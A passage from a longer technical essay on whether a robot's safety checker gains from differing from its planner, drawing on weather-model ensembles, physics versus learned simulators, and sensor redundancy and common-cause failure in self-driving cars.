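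The owner can reduce the false alarms by training the checker on both the warehouse and office recordings. The checker would then also learn from any wrong labels in the warehouse data, so the owner should first check how those labels mark glass. If the office labels are correct, the planner should be trained on the office recordings too. Withholding them would keep the two models more different, but only because the planner would be worse at glass doors.

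## Does pairing a physics-based simulator with a learned model help?

A physics-based simulator can differ from a learned planner without anyone withholding data from either, because its predictions come from equations. Suppose the robot has to stop in front of the glass door. If it brakes as hard as the floor allows, its stopping distance is

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is the speed, *μ* the friction coefficient of the floor and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 0.41 m on a dry floor with *μ* = 0.5 and 1.02 m on a wet floor with *μ* = 0.2. A network fitted only to runs on dry floors may well predict 0.41 m for both. The equation gives the right distance even for a floor on which no robot has ever driven.

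But the simulator's equations treat the robot and its load as a single solid block, so it will be wrong about a half-full drum whose contents slosh forward during braking. A network trained on many runs with drums can predict this effect without an equation for it. The simulator should therefore fail mostly when an effect it omits matters, and the network when it has little training data for the situation. If those situations differ, the two difficulty functions will have a low or even negative covariance, which is what a checker needs.

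This argument has gaps. The simulator needs a value for *μ*, and if engineers estimate it from the planner's dry runs, the simulator will also predict 0.41 m. Some situations are also hard for both kinds of model. A crate bursting open on a forklift is hard to describe accurately with equations, and few recordings show one because warehouses try to prevent such accidents.

We can test the argument in weather forecasting, since several centres run both physics-based and learned models every day and can compare each forecast with what happened.

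### Three weather models in one blend

Forecasters usually run a model many times from slightly different starting states. The set of forecasts is an *ensemble*, and each run is a *member*. If 15 of 50 members predict temperatures below freezing, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of frost.

In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues at the University of Exeter and the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, compared blends of three ensembles. The Met Office's MOGREPS-UK is physics-based and has a fine grid over the UK. The other two, the physics-based IFS and the learned model AIFS-CRPS, come from ECMWF, the European centre that produced the ERA5 reanalysis.

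The main test covered forecasts of midnight temperatures at sites around the UK, made one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. In each two-model blend, the more accurate model got 80% of the weight and the other 20%. MOGREPS-UK was the most accurate of the three models up to day four.

Blending the physics-based MOGREPS-UK with the learned AIFS-CRPS beat either model alone at every range. Blending MOGREPS-UK with the IFS, another physics-based model, worked almost as well. Blending the IFS with AIFS-CRPS did worse than both of those blends at almost every range, even though it also paired a physics-based model with a learned one. So the improvement didn't depend on having one model of each kind.

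To find out where it came from, Nkuiate and colleagues split the blend's score into two parts. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for which lower is better. Let *F*(*t*) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below *t*. The error at *t* is *F*(*t*) − 1 if the temperature did turn out to be at or below *t*, and *F*(*t*) if it didn't. Squaring the errors and adding them up over all values of *t* gives the CRPS. For a blend with weights *w*,

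CRPS(blend) = Σ *w*ᵢ CRPSᵢ − Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ,

where the second sum counts each pair of models once and

*C*ᵢⱼ = ∫ (*F*ᵢ(*t*) − *F*ⱼ(*t*))² d*t*.

The first term is the average score of the models in the blend. The second is their diversity, which is zero if they always make the same forecast and otherwise improves the blend's score.

| Blend | Kinds of model | Centres | Diversity at 48 hours, as a share of the blend's score |
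|---|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS | Physics and learned | Different | About 12% |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | Physics and physics | Different | About 11% |
| IFS and AIFS-CRPS | Physics and learned | Same | About 9% |

The reductions are slightly smaller as a share of the models' average score, at about 11%, 10% and 8%. Pairing MOGREPS-UK with a learned model instead of a physics-based one added about one percentage point of diversity, while pairing AIFS-CRPS with a physics-based model from another centre instead of the IFS added about three.

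Nkuiate and colleagues attribute the low diversity of the ECMWF pair to shared ancestry, because AIFS-CRPS learned from ERA5, which ECMWF made with the IFS. This is plausible, but MOGREPS-UK also has a finer grid. Its spacing is about 2 km, while the team used both ECMWF models at about 25 km, so some of the extra diversity may come from hills and coasts that the coarser grid smooths out. A better test would pair the IFS with a learned model that had no ERA5 in its training data, such as the German model that avoided the cold drift in WP-MIP.

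The differences between the blends are also small, and they come from one country and mostly one winter. A check in July 2025 confirmed only that the blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS still beat each model alone. The models' accuracy mattered more than their diversity. Nkuiate and colleagues note that the difference between 12% and 11% hardly affected the final scores, and that the ECMWF pair did worse largely because it lacked MOGREPS-UK, the most accurate model.

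A more basic problem for a robot's checker is that the observed temperature cancels out of the diversity term, so the term measures how much the models disagree, regardless of whether either is right.

| Predictions | Average score | Diversity | Blend's score | Models that miss the frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C and 1 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 | Both |
| 1 °C and −3 °C | 2 | 1 | 1 | One |
| 1 °C and 5 °C | 4 | 1 | 3 | Both |

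The last two pairs have the same diversity, but the second model would have warned of frost in only one of them. In the other, it is even further from a warning than the first model. A checker that errs badly in the same direction as the planner would therefore look as diverse as one that corrects the planner's error.

### What a learned model inherits

To make a reanalysis such as ERA5, ECMWF runs a physics-based model a few hours ahead, adjusts the result towards the observations, and repeats from the adjusted state. The adjustments remove much of the model's error over well-observed regions, but where observations are sparse, the reanalysis is mostly the model's forecast. A network trained on the reanalysis can't distinguish the remaining errors from real weather.

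Comparing two such datasets may not reveal these errors. *HealDA* (2026), which describes a learned system for estimating the current state of the atmosphere, compares ERA5 with the operational analysis that ECMWF uses to start its forecasts. Because the two share input data and have similar components, the difference between them probably understates ERA5's true error, especially where both have the same bias. Similarly, a warehouse owner who compares two maps built from the same camera images may miss errors that both maps share.

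Many learned weather models also start their forecasts from a state estimate made with a physics-based model. For example, AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's operational ensemble based on AIFS-CRPS, uses the IFS's starting states. So AIFS-ENS and the IFS can share errors through both the training data and the state estimate.

The second way can matter a lot. In the WP-MIP comparison, centres ran their models both from their own starting states and from ECMWF's. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that every physics-based model became more accurate when it started from ECMWF's state. The German model's typical error in temperature about five kilometres up became indistinguishable from the IFS's. On this measure, the German model's disadvantage seems to have come entirely from its starting state, not its equations.

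This suggests that giving a checker the planner's state estimate could cancel much of the benefit of giving it different equations. It doesn't prove that the two models were wrong in the same places, because errors with the same average can have different patterns.

Two of the learned models in WP-MIP, from Canada and the US, also became more accurate between days three and seven when they started from ECMWF's state. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues are cautious about why. The better state may have helped, or the models may have done well because they were trained on similar states. A network might likewise do best with maps that resemble its training maps, including their mistakes.

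In a small comparison of ensembles from NOAA, the US weather agency, the learned and physics-based models had very similar errors. *Understanding Similarities and Differences Between Data-Driven AI Model-Based and Physics Model-Based Ensemble* (2025) compares their 16-day forecasts for the United States from one winter date and one summer date. The learned ensemble is based on GraphCast, and both ensembles had 31 members and the same starting conditions. Their average errors rose and fell together, and so did their biases, even when one ensemble was too warm and the other too cold.

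The learned and physics-based ensembles were also uncertain about the same places. Maps of the spread among each ensemble's members had an average correlation of about 0.8. The comparison also picked each ensemble's most accurate member at each point on the map. The learned ensemble's best members were generally no better than the physics-based ensemble's, so the learned ensemble added little that the physics-based one didn't already contain.

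The preprint doesn't establish how much of the similarity came from the shared starting conditions. It could also have come from GraphCast having learned the physics from ERA5, or from some weather being harder to predict, and two dates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The learned ensemble's spread was also too narrow for most of the forecast, which would limit what its best members could add. And when errors are averaged over a whole country, those of two models can rise and fall together even if the models are wrong about different states within it.

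A larger study of the ECMWF pair, *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (Bonte and Vannitsem, 2026), found more difference. It compared the IFS and AIFS-ENS on 100 dates in 2025, again from the same starting states. It looked at the patterns in which each ensemble's members differed, such as a storm lying further north or south. An angle of 0° between two patterns means they match, and 90° means they have nothing in common.

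The angles between the most closely matched directions in the two ensembles began at 0° because both ensembles started from the same disturbances. Within about 50 hours, these angles were spread evenly between 20° and 90°, so the ensembles' uncertainty was nearly the same for some features of the weather and quite different for others. Individual members that started from the same state also moved apart, by about 50° at first and eventually by nearly 90°, so the learned model was clearly not just a copy of the physics-based one.

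However, these angles describe how the ensembles represent uncertainty, not whether they make the same mistakes. Bonte and Vannitsem also found that 50 members were too few to map all the patterns reliably. Two ensembles from the same model might not overlap completely either, and they suggest that the two models' underlying uncertainties could be the same. Both models' actual errors tended to be largest in the same regions, particularly over the southern oceans.

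Most of the physics-based models in WP-MIP kept a steady temperature bias, whereas most of the learned models drifted colder. Among the physics-based models, the Brazilian one cooled substantially, and the British and German ones warmed slightly. Physics-based models from different centres are therefore somewhat diverse themselves, which may be why the IFS paired so well with MOGREPS-UK.

### Mixing the forecasts or steering the model

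NOAA now runs a hybrid ensemble of 31 physics-based and 31 learned members. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that it consistently beats both halves across all major atmospheric fields. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that it does so on most major measures.

Having more members would reduce the error by itself, but probably not by much. If the members and the real weather were interchangeable draws from one distribution, the squared error of an average over *n* members would be proportional to 1 + 1/*n*. Going from 31 members to 62 would reduce it by 1.6%. Any further reduction has to come from the differences between the two halves of the ensemble.

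These differences arise even though the halves are closely related. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the learned half starts from the physics-based ensemble's states. Its training data also include analyses that NOAA makes with its physics-based model. A second model can therefore still help when it shares the first one's starting state. But NOAA's result can't show whether a learned half helps more than another centre's physics-based ensemble would. The British study made that comparison and found little difference.

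The hybrid is worse than its physics-based half at forecasting how strong a hurricane will be. Learned weather models often make hurricanes too weak, so mixing them in dilutes the physics-based members' warnings. If 10 of the 31 physics-based members predict a dangerous storm and none of the 31 learned ones do, the physics-based ensemble alone gives a 32% chance of one, but the hybrid gives 16%. With a limit of 25%, the hybrid would accept a plan that the physics-based ensemble would reject. A checker with a veto would avoid this problem, so a warehouse owner with two kinds of model should let each one reject plans separately before averaging their predictions, and accept the additional false alarms.

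ECMWF has tried a closer combination, in which the learned model steers the physics-based one. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) ran the IFS while pulling its winds and temperatures towards a learned forecast at scales larger than about 2,000 km. The IFS's own equations determined the smaller features. Predictions in the tropics stayed useful for up to two days longer than before. Forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks also improved, without making the storms too weak.

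Near the ground, the improvement reached 15% when the team measured it against ECMWF's own analysis, but was typically 1–3% against weather stations. Part of the gap may exist because stations measure local conditions that no global model represents, which adds an error that neither version can reduce.

Steering a physics-based model with a learned one is attractive for forecasting but undesirable if the first is meant to check the second. If the learned model puts a large weather system in the wrong place, it also pulls the physics-based model towards that place. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues saw errors carry over this way in a Canadian hybrid, which took on the cooling trend of the learned model guiding it. A warehouse simulator would have the same problem if it took the planner's prediction of where the forklifts will go and calculated only the robot's own motion. It could model the robot's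 braking perfectly and still share every error in the planner's forklift predictions.

### Record heat and missing storms

If the original argument is right, learned models will do worst in situations beyond their training data. Record-breaking weather is a good test because, by definition, the training period has no example of it at that location.

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that learned models underestimated record heat more than physics-based ones did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues dispute this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), arguing that the earlier study compared learned models designed to predict the average outcome with a single run of a physics-based model.

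Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow will be either 34 °C or 42 °C with equal probability. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 38 °C, so it never predicts a new record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single physics-based run gives either 34 °C or 42 °C, so it predicts a new record half of the time. The network fails because of its training objective, not because of missing data.

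The same problem can easily arise in a warehouse. If a forklift is about to pass either to the left or to the right of a pillar, the average of the two paths runs into the pillar. A network that predicts the average would wrongly show both sides as clear, and so would another network with the same objective. A simulator that follows each path separately would detect a collision on either side.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared whole ensembles' forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Two were learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and the third was the IFS. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, month and time of day. An ensemble missed a record completely if every member was too cool.

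| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed for every 100 forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 148 |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | About 97 |

Here the learned models did better where, according to the argument, they should have done worse. The second row suggests that much of the gap arose mostly because the raw IFS ensemble was too cool and its spread was too narrow, rather than because it couldn't represent extreme heat. A linear adjustment of the IFS's average and spread, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, brought the share of missed records down to the learned models' level. The adjustment went too far, though, and produced many false warnings. On a score that counts both missed records and false warnings, the learned models still beat the corrected IFS.

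The ranking also depends on the dataset that supplies the records. ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The figures above come from the operational analysis, which the learned models were also trained on. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, most of the learned models' advantage disappeared, and the IFS did better on some measures. An older learned model trained only on ERA5 did best against ERA5 and worst against the operational analysis.

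Anyone who tests a planner against a checker should therefore avoid reference data that share an origin with only one of them. Weather station readings are a more independent reference, though both analyses also use them. Measured against station readings, the learned ensembles missed 50–52% of records and the IFS missed 62–63%, so the learned ensembles still did better, but by a smaller margin.

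Someone buying a checker needs the joint failure rate, which none of these figures measures. If one model misses 62% of the station records and the other misses 50%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 12% to 50%, depending on how much their misses overlap. It would be 31% if the misses were independent.

The study's city-by-city account of the July 2022 heatwave includes an example of useful disagreement. In Brussels, the IFS was too cool at every lead time shown, while the learned models were at first too hot. In London, the actual temperature was higher than every IFS ensemble member predicted 12 hours ahead, while WeatherGen still gave it a substantial probability. In Paris, both kinds of model captured the event. The two kinds can therefore err in opposite directions even when they start from the same centre's analyses, though one heatwave can't show how often this happens.

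A record temperature in one city may not be a new situation for a learned model, because its training data includes similar heat elsewhere. Removing a whole class of events from the training data is a harsher test. Sun and colleagues did this with tropical cyclones in a 2025 paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained a learned model, FourCastNet, without storms of categories 3 to 5 and tested it on category 5 storms. Its accuracy for ordinary weather hardly changed, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. Versions trained on strong storms in other oceans showed some skill.

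This result supports the original argument more strongly than the record temperatures contradict it, because physics-based models don't need examples of a category 5 storm. For the warehouse, it suggests that a learned model can apply what it learned about glass doors at one site to another. If its training included no transparent obstacles at all, ordinary driving tests may not reveal the problem.

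### Right about each part, wrong about the whole

The two kinds of model may also differ in how well they predict things that vary together. For example, two forklifts might always pass a pillar on opposite sides, with each going left half of the time, so that both sides are always blocked. A model can predict each forklift's chances perfectly but treat the two as unrelated, and so conclude that there is a 50% chance that one side is free.

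Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found a similar failure in a learned model of sea level. The model predicted weekly levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. Its forecasts for each gauge were better than random draws from past years, but its predictions of how the gauges varied together were worse than those draws. A common score meant to cover both barely reflected the failure.

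The largest error was for Atlantic City and New York's Battery, whose levels normally move almost in step. Howard and Barnes think the model correlated the two too strongly, so the problem wasn't simply that it ignored the connections, and scaling all the correlations up or down would not fix it.

They then tried a toy atmosphere of 40 variables in a ring, which let them produce as much training data as they wanted. Even the equivalent of 170 years of data didn't close the gap. They also divided each model's skill at predicting the variables jointly by its skill at predicting them one at a time. The ratio was 0.75 for the learned ensemble and 0.91 for an equation-based ensemble with the same spread. For a learned model that makes only one prediction from each starting state, it was between 0.42 and 0.58.

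This result is weaker evidence for pairing the two kinds than it appears, because the test gave the equations a large advantage. The equation-based ensemble used exactly the equations that had generated the toy atmosphere, and no simulator of a real warehouse has exact equations. The result shows that errors in a starting state don't by themselves spoil joint predictions much when the equations are perfect. The test didn't measure how well a simulator does when it has the wrong friction or leaves out how forklift drivers react to each other. The sea-level experiment used real conditions but didn't include a physics-based model for comparison.

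### Simulators for cars and robots

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial driving simulators. Both simulators revealed weaknesses in the system, but they differed notably in which tests ended in a safety violation and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator.

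Even two physics-based simulators can disagree enough to be worth comparing. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. They may also agree only because both leave out the same thing.

In their 2024 paper *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola and colleagues ran a lane-keeping system in two simulators, which they call "digital siblings", and predicted a failure only when both simulators indicated one. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. They checked these predictions against a third simulator, built to match a small physical car, so they would have missed errors common to all three.

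The agreement rule suits engineers who have many tests and want to avoid investigating false alarms. A checker on a moving robot has to use the opposite rule and stop the robot if either model predicts harm. Suppose each of two simulators misses 10% of harmful plans and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful plans missed | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
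| One simulator alone | 10% | 5% |
| Predict harm only if both do | 19% | 0.25% |
| Predict harm if either does | 1% | 9.75% |

An evaluation that finds a pair of simulators works well for testing may therefore have measured how well each simulator screens out the other's false alarms. That result is little evidence of whether they miss the same accidents.

Physics engines from different developers probably miss some of the same effects, especially when objects touch. Engines for robots commonly treat objects as rigid, reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points, and describe friction with a few fixed numbers. These simplifications make the calculation fast, but engines that share them can make the same errors about a cardboard box whose corner crumples, just as different climate models can share errors about clouds.

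A learned model could help here if it was trained on recordings of crumpling boxes. Robotics groups have begun to test control software inside learned video models, which generate what the robot's camera would show after each action. Nobody has to specify the stiffness of cardboard for these models. Their weaknesses also seem different from those of a physics engine. Luo and colleagues' video models handled tipping boxes badly, but these are easy for an engine that has a box's exact position and weight distribution, because the tipping point follows from elementary mechanics.

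That makes the combination promising for robots, but hardly anyone seems to have counted how often a physics engine and a learned model fail on the same robot plans. The weather results suggest that training a learned planner in the same simulator its checker runs on could spoil the benefit, because the two would be related, just as AIFS-CRPS is related to the IFS. For example, a second copy of MuJoCo would be a poor check on the world model in *Verify2Act*, since both would leave out the robot's arm if they used the same simulated scene.

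A different engine would remove bugs specific to MuJoCo, but the arm would still be missing if the engineers copied the scene across. Real recordings could supply the arm. Engineers could measure the wet floor's friction separately, for example by dragging a weighted block across it and measuring the force, which gives *μ* without using any of the planner's driving data.

The planner might aim to stop half a metre short of the glass door from 2 m/s but allow only 0.41 m for braking. With its own measurement of the friction coefficient *μ*, the simulator can correctly reject this plan, but only if its state estimate includes the door.

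## Which errors do different sensors catch, and which do they share?

The checker may need a different type of sensor to include the door in its state estimate. A second copy of the planner's sensor helps if the first one breaks, but not in conditions where every sensor of that type fails.

Sensors of the same type can fail together, as probably happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. All three were the same type, and French investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked them at about the same time. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control, although the probes were working again within about a minute.

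The readings disagreed and the aircraft's computers detected the disagreement, so this wasn't strictly a common-mode error. But comparing three blocked probes couldn't recover the true speed. That takes a source that doesn't depend on air pressure in a tube. Pilots have a procedure that uses engine thrust and nose angle instead, which they set to values that reliably produce a safe speed.

### Light, radio and sound

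Robots and cars mostly use four types of sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) reviews what goes wrong with the first three in the table.

| Sensor | How it measures | What it is good at | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records incoming light, from which software infers distance | Fine detail, such as lane markings and traffic lights | Darkness, glare, fog, drops on the lens |
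| Lidar | Times laser pulses or measures their change in frequency | Precise 3D shapes, by day or night | Fog, rain, snow, glass, dark surfaces that absorb the laser |
| Radar | Sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes | Distance and speed, even in darkness or fog | Echoes that bounce off walls, other radars, water or dirt on its cover |
| Ultrasound | Times the echo of a sound pulse | Nearby surfaces, including glass | Slanted or soft surfaces, wind, long distances |

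Fog impairs cameras and lidar more than radar, largely because of wavelength. Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is larger than the wavelength of visible light or a lidar's laser, so they scatter both. Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass the droplets almost undisturbed. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, so heavy rain weakens radar somewhat, and a film of water on the radar's cover weakens it further.

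Air temperature causes distance errors in ultrasound but not in the other sensors. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so in a freezer at −20 °C, an ultrasound sensor that assumes room temperature will place a wall 2 m away at about 2.15 m.

The best second sensor therefore depends on where the machine works. Lidar adds a lot to a camera in a dark, dry warehouse but less on a foggy road, where radar would be a better choice.

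### The case for separate channels

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based a safety argument on such differences. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. They wanted self-driving cars to cause at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving, about as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year.

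One proposed car design uses three subsystems based on different technologies, and a majority vote decides whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a *safety-critical miss*, treating a dangerous situation as safe, only if at least two subsystems miss the danger. It makes a *safety-critical ghost*, treating a safe situation as dangerous, only if at least two subsystems report a danger that isn't there.

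The argument doesn't require full independence. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the same kind of mistake by two subsystems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the mistakes *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

P(*r*₁ and *r*₂) ≤ *c* · P(*r*₁) · P(*r*₂).

With *c* = 1, the subsystems make the mistake together no more often than independent ones would, and with *c* = 10, up to ten times as often. The condition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often than chance does no harm.

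Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most *p* per hour. Two given subsystems then miss a danger together with probability at most *cp*². There are three pairs, so the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the limit for both kinds of mistake together is 6*cp*². For this to be one in a billion with *c* = 1, each subsystem can make each kind of mistake once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem requires on the order of 100,000 hours of data.

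The argument still holds with some dependence, because the 77,000 hours grow only with the square root of *c*. At *c* = 100, they become about 775,000 hours, still far less than a billion. But *c* is 77,000 if two subsystems each fail once in 77,000 hours and always fail together.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave physical reasons for expecting *c* to be small, but didn't measure it. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the two to make different mistakes. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may falsely detect one because its pulses reflect off particles in the air.

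The argument for cameras and lidar is the weaker of the two. According to Possenti and colleagues, fog also shortens a lidar's range and reduces the number of points it returns. A camera and a lidar can therefore both miss the same distant car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the lidar subsystem to require slow driving in such conditions, which would make misses and sudden stops less dangerous. This works only if the subsystem detects that its view is poor.

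Different sensors can also miss the same object for different physical reasons. A pedestrian in a dark raincoat at night gives a camera little contrast, may absorb much of a lidar's light, and returns a weaker radar echo than a car does. Similarly, in the software experiments, programs with unrelated faults failed on the same inputs.

Even a rare shared condition can raise *c* considerably, as a few hard cases did for the warehouse models. Suppose it rains heavily in 2% of hours, and each of two channels fails once in 1,000 hours of heavy rain and once in 100,000 other hours. If their failures are independent within each condition, they fail together about once in 50 million hours. They would do so only once in 1.1 billion hours if their failures were independent overall, so *c* is about 23. If the second channel's higher failure rate instead applied to a different 2% of hours, all dry, such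 as those spent among metal structures that interfere with radar, *c* would be about 0.6.

### One world model or two

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a design with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything relevant to driving and build a complete world model from it. The car then applies the same safety rules to each model separately. Mobileye tested each channel in its own fleet of cars. In the finished car, the camera channel is the main one and the other is a backup.

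The more common approach is to *fuse* the sensors, combining all their readings into one world model. A car that does this may carry as many sensors as Mobileye's, but if its planner and checker both use the fused model, they share a single state estimate.

Fusion has the advantage of combining weak evidence. Suppose the odds of an obstacle are 1 to 20, and the camera's and the radar's readings are each nine times as likely if there is an obstacle as if there isn't. Either reading alone raises the probability to 31%. If the errors in the readings are unrelated, the two together raise it to 80%. With a reporting threshold of 50%, a fused system will detect this obstacle even though two separate channels would both miss it.

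Weast (2020), who worked at Intel when it owned Mobileye, argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* for two separate channels that can each drive the car alone, instead of one fused system. He writes that a fused system depends on all its sensors, so it may not be able to interpret the scene if there is mud on the front camera or if metal plates on the road confuse the radar.

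Weast also multiplies the channels' failure rates. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, they fail together once in 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving makes it 2,000 times safer. Both ratios depend on Weast's assumption that the channels fail independently.

Mobileye claims in *True Redundancy* that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, compared with hundreds of millions for each software update to a fused system. These figures, too, are useful only if the channels rarely fail together.

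A car with two channels has the same choice of rules as the paired simulators. Braking when either channel reports a danger limits misses to a rate of *cp*² but allows ghosts at a rate of up to 2*p*. Braking only when both channels report a danger swaps these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require both kinds of mistake to be rare, and only a majority vote among three channels achieves that.

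### How much sharing the argument can tolerate

Two independent channels that each fail once in about 31,600 hours fail together once in a billion hours. The next table adds a share of failures with a cause common to both channels.

| Share of one channel's failures with a common cause | Both fail once in | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion hours | Equal |
| 0.01% | 240 million hours | 4 times as often |
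| 0.1% | 31 million hours | 33 times |
| 1% | 3.2 million hours | About 300 times |
| 7% | 450,000 hours | 2,200 times |
| 40% | 79,000 hours | 12,600 times |

The last column is the smallest *c* that would satisfy the definition. If 1% of one channel's failures are shared, the joint rate is about 300 times higher. To restore a rate of one joint failure in a billion hours, each channel could fail only once in about 10 million hours, and testing would have to demonstrate that. A 1% share isn't pessimistic. The last two rows use the ends of the range Littlewood cited for common-cause failures in hardware.

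Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, made the same point using the φ correlation. If two channels have the same small failure rate *p*, then

P(both fail) ≈ φ*p* + *p*².

The first term is larger than the second unless φ is about as small as *p*. In the most favourable scenario, each channel could fail about once in 70,000 km, so φ would have to be around 0.000014.

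In that scenario, testing the whole system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Testing two independent channels would take only 52 million. If the channels' errors have a correlation of φ = 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues call extremely weak, it would take 37 billion. The correlation alone limits the saving to a factor of 100, and testing the two channels separately reduces it to about 40.

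Confirming that φ is small enough also takes a lot of data. In a test with *N* cases, chance alone shifts the measured correlation by about 1/√*N*, so distinguishing a φ of about *p* from zero requires an *N* of around 1/*p*². Since *p*² is the joint failure rate that the channels are supposed to achieve, this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured φ between small neural networks on three simple tasks.

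| What differed between the networks | Task | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, method of setting the initial weights, both or neither | Handwritten letters | 0.71 |
| The same | Small photographs | 0.73–0.74 |
| Training data, with or without the other changes | Handwritten letters | 0.57–0.58 |
| The same | Small photographs | 0.65–0.66 |
| Angle of view | Three-dimensional digits | 0.24 on average |

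Changing the architecture or how the initial weights were set made hardly any difference. Separate training data helped more, but two letter networks trained on separate data still repeated about 62% of each other's errors. Networks with the same accuracy and independent errors would have repeated about 10%.

Gottschalk and colleagues showed each digit to five networks, rotating it to a fixed angle for each network. This produced much lower correlations. Still, all five networks were wrong on the same digits about 3% of the time, whereas independent networks with the same accuracies would all have been wrong about 0.1% of the time.

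Some of the drop in correlation may come from lower accuracy rather than from the different views. The digit networks were about 70–82% accurate, compared with about 90% for the letter networks, so they may have made more near-random errors, like the weaker language-model judges.

The letter networks' failures coincided most when the networks were confident. In the half of the images with the lowest combined uncertainty, φ was at least 0.96, even for networks with separate training data. Ambiguous or mislabelled letters may explain some of this. If they don't explain the rest, a network used to check another could not treat confidence as a sign that the other was right.

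Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the letter networks during training for repeating each other's errors. A strong penalty reduced φ to below 0.3, but the average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, reducing φ to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point.

They warn that these results do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as cameras, lidar and radar. Two views of a digit are both images, whereas radar can measure an object's speed in complete darkness. The correlation between camera and radar errors may well be much lower than 0.24, but even a correlation a hundred times lower would be about 170 times too high for the testing argument in their most favourable scenario.

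### Faults that different physics doesn't prevent

Some faults have little to do with what a sensor measures. Possenti and colleagues sort faults into five categories (hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these) and list the types of sensor each fault can affect. Many hardware faults are specific to one type, such as dead pixels in a camera or a worn scanning mechanism in a lidar. But cameras, lidar and radar can all have misalignment, wrong timestamps, lost data and crashed drivers (the programs a computer uses to communicate with its sensors).

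Whether a fault correlates the errors of two channels depends on whether one cause can produce it in both. A fault that can affect all three types may still affect them at different times.

Comparing camera and lidar channels can reveal a misalignment that affects only one of them. If vibration turns a camera by 1°, the camera channel places a pedestrian 50 m away about 0.9 m too far to one side. The lidar channel still has the right position, so the two disagree. But if a workshop aligned both sensors to the same badly placed target, both channels have the same error and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

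A shared clock can cause the same problem. If it makes both channels treat readings that are 0.1 seconds old as current, a car moving at 20 m/s is 2 m ahead of where both channels place it. A failure in a shared device driver could cut off both channels at once, but engineers can program the car to stop when data stop arriving. Wrong but plausible readings are harder to detect than missing ones.

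Faults can also make each other worse. Possenti and colleagues give the example of fog combined with a camera and a lidar that have drifted out of alignment. The fog weakens both sensors' readings, and the system can no longer match the objects detected by one sensor to those detected by the other.

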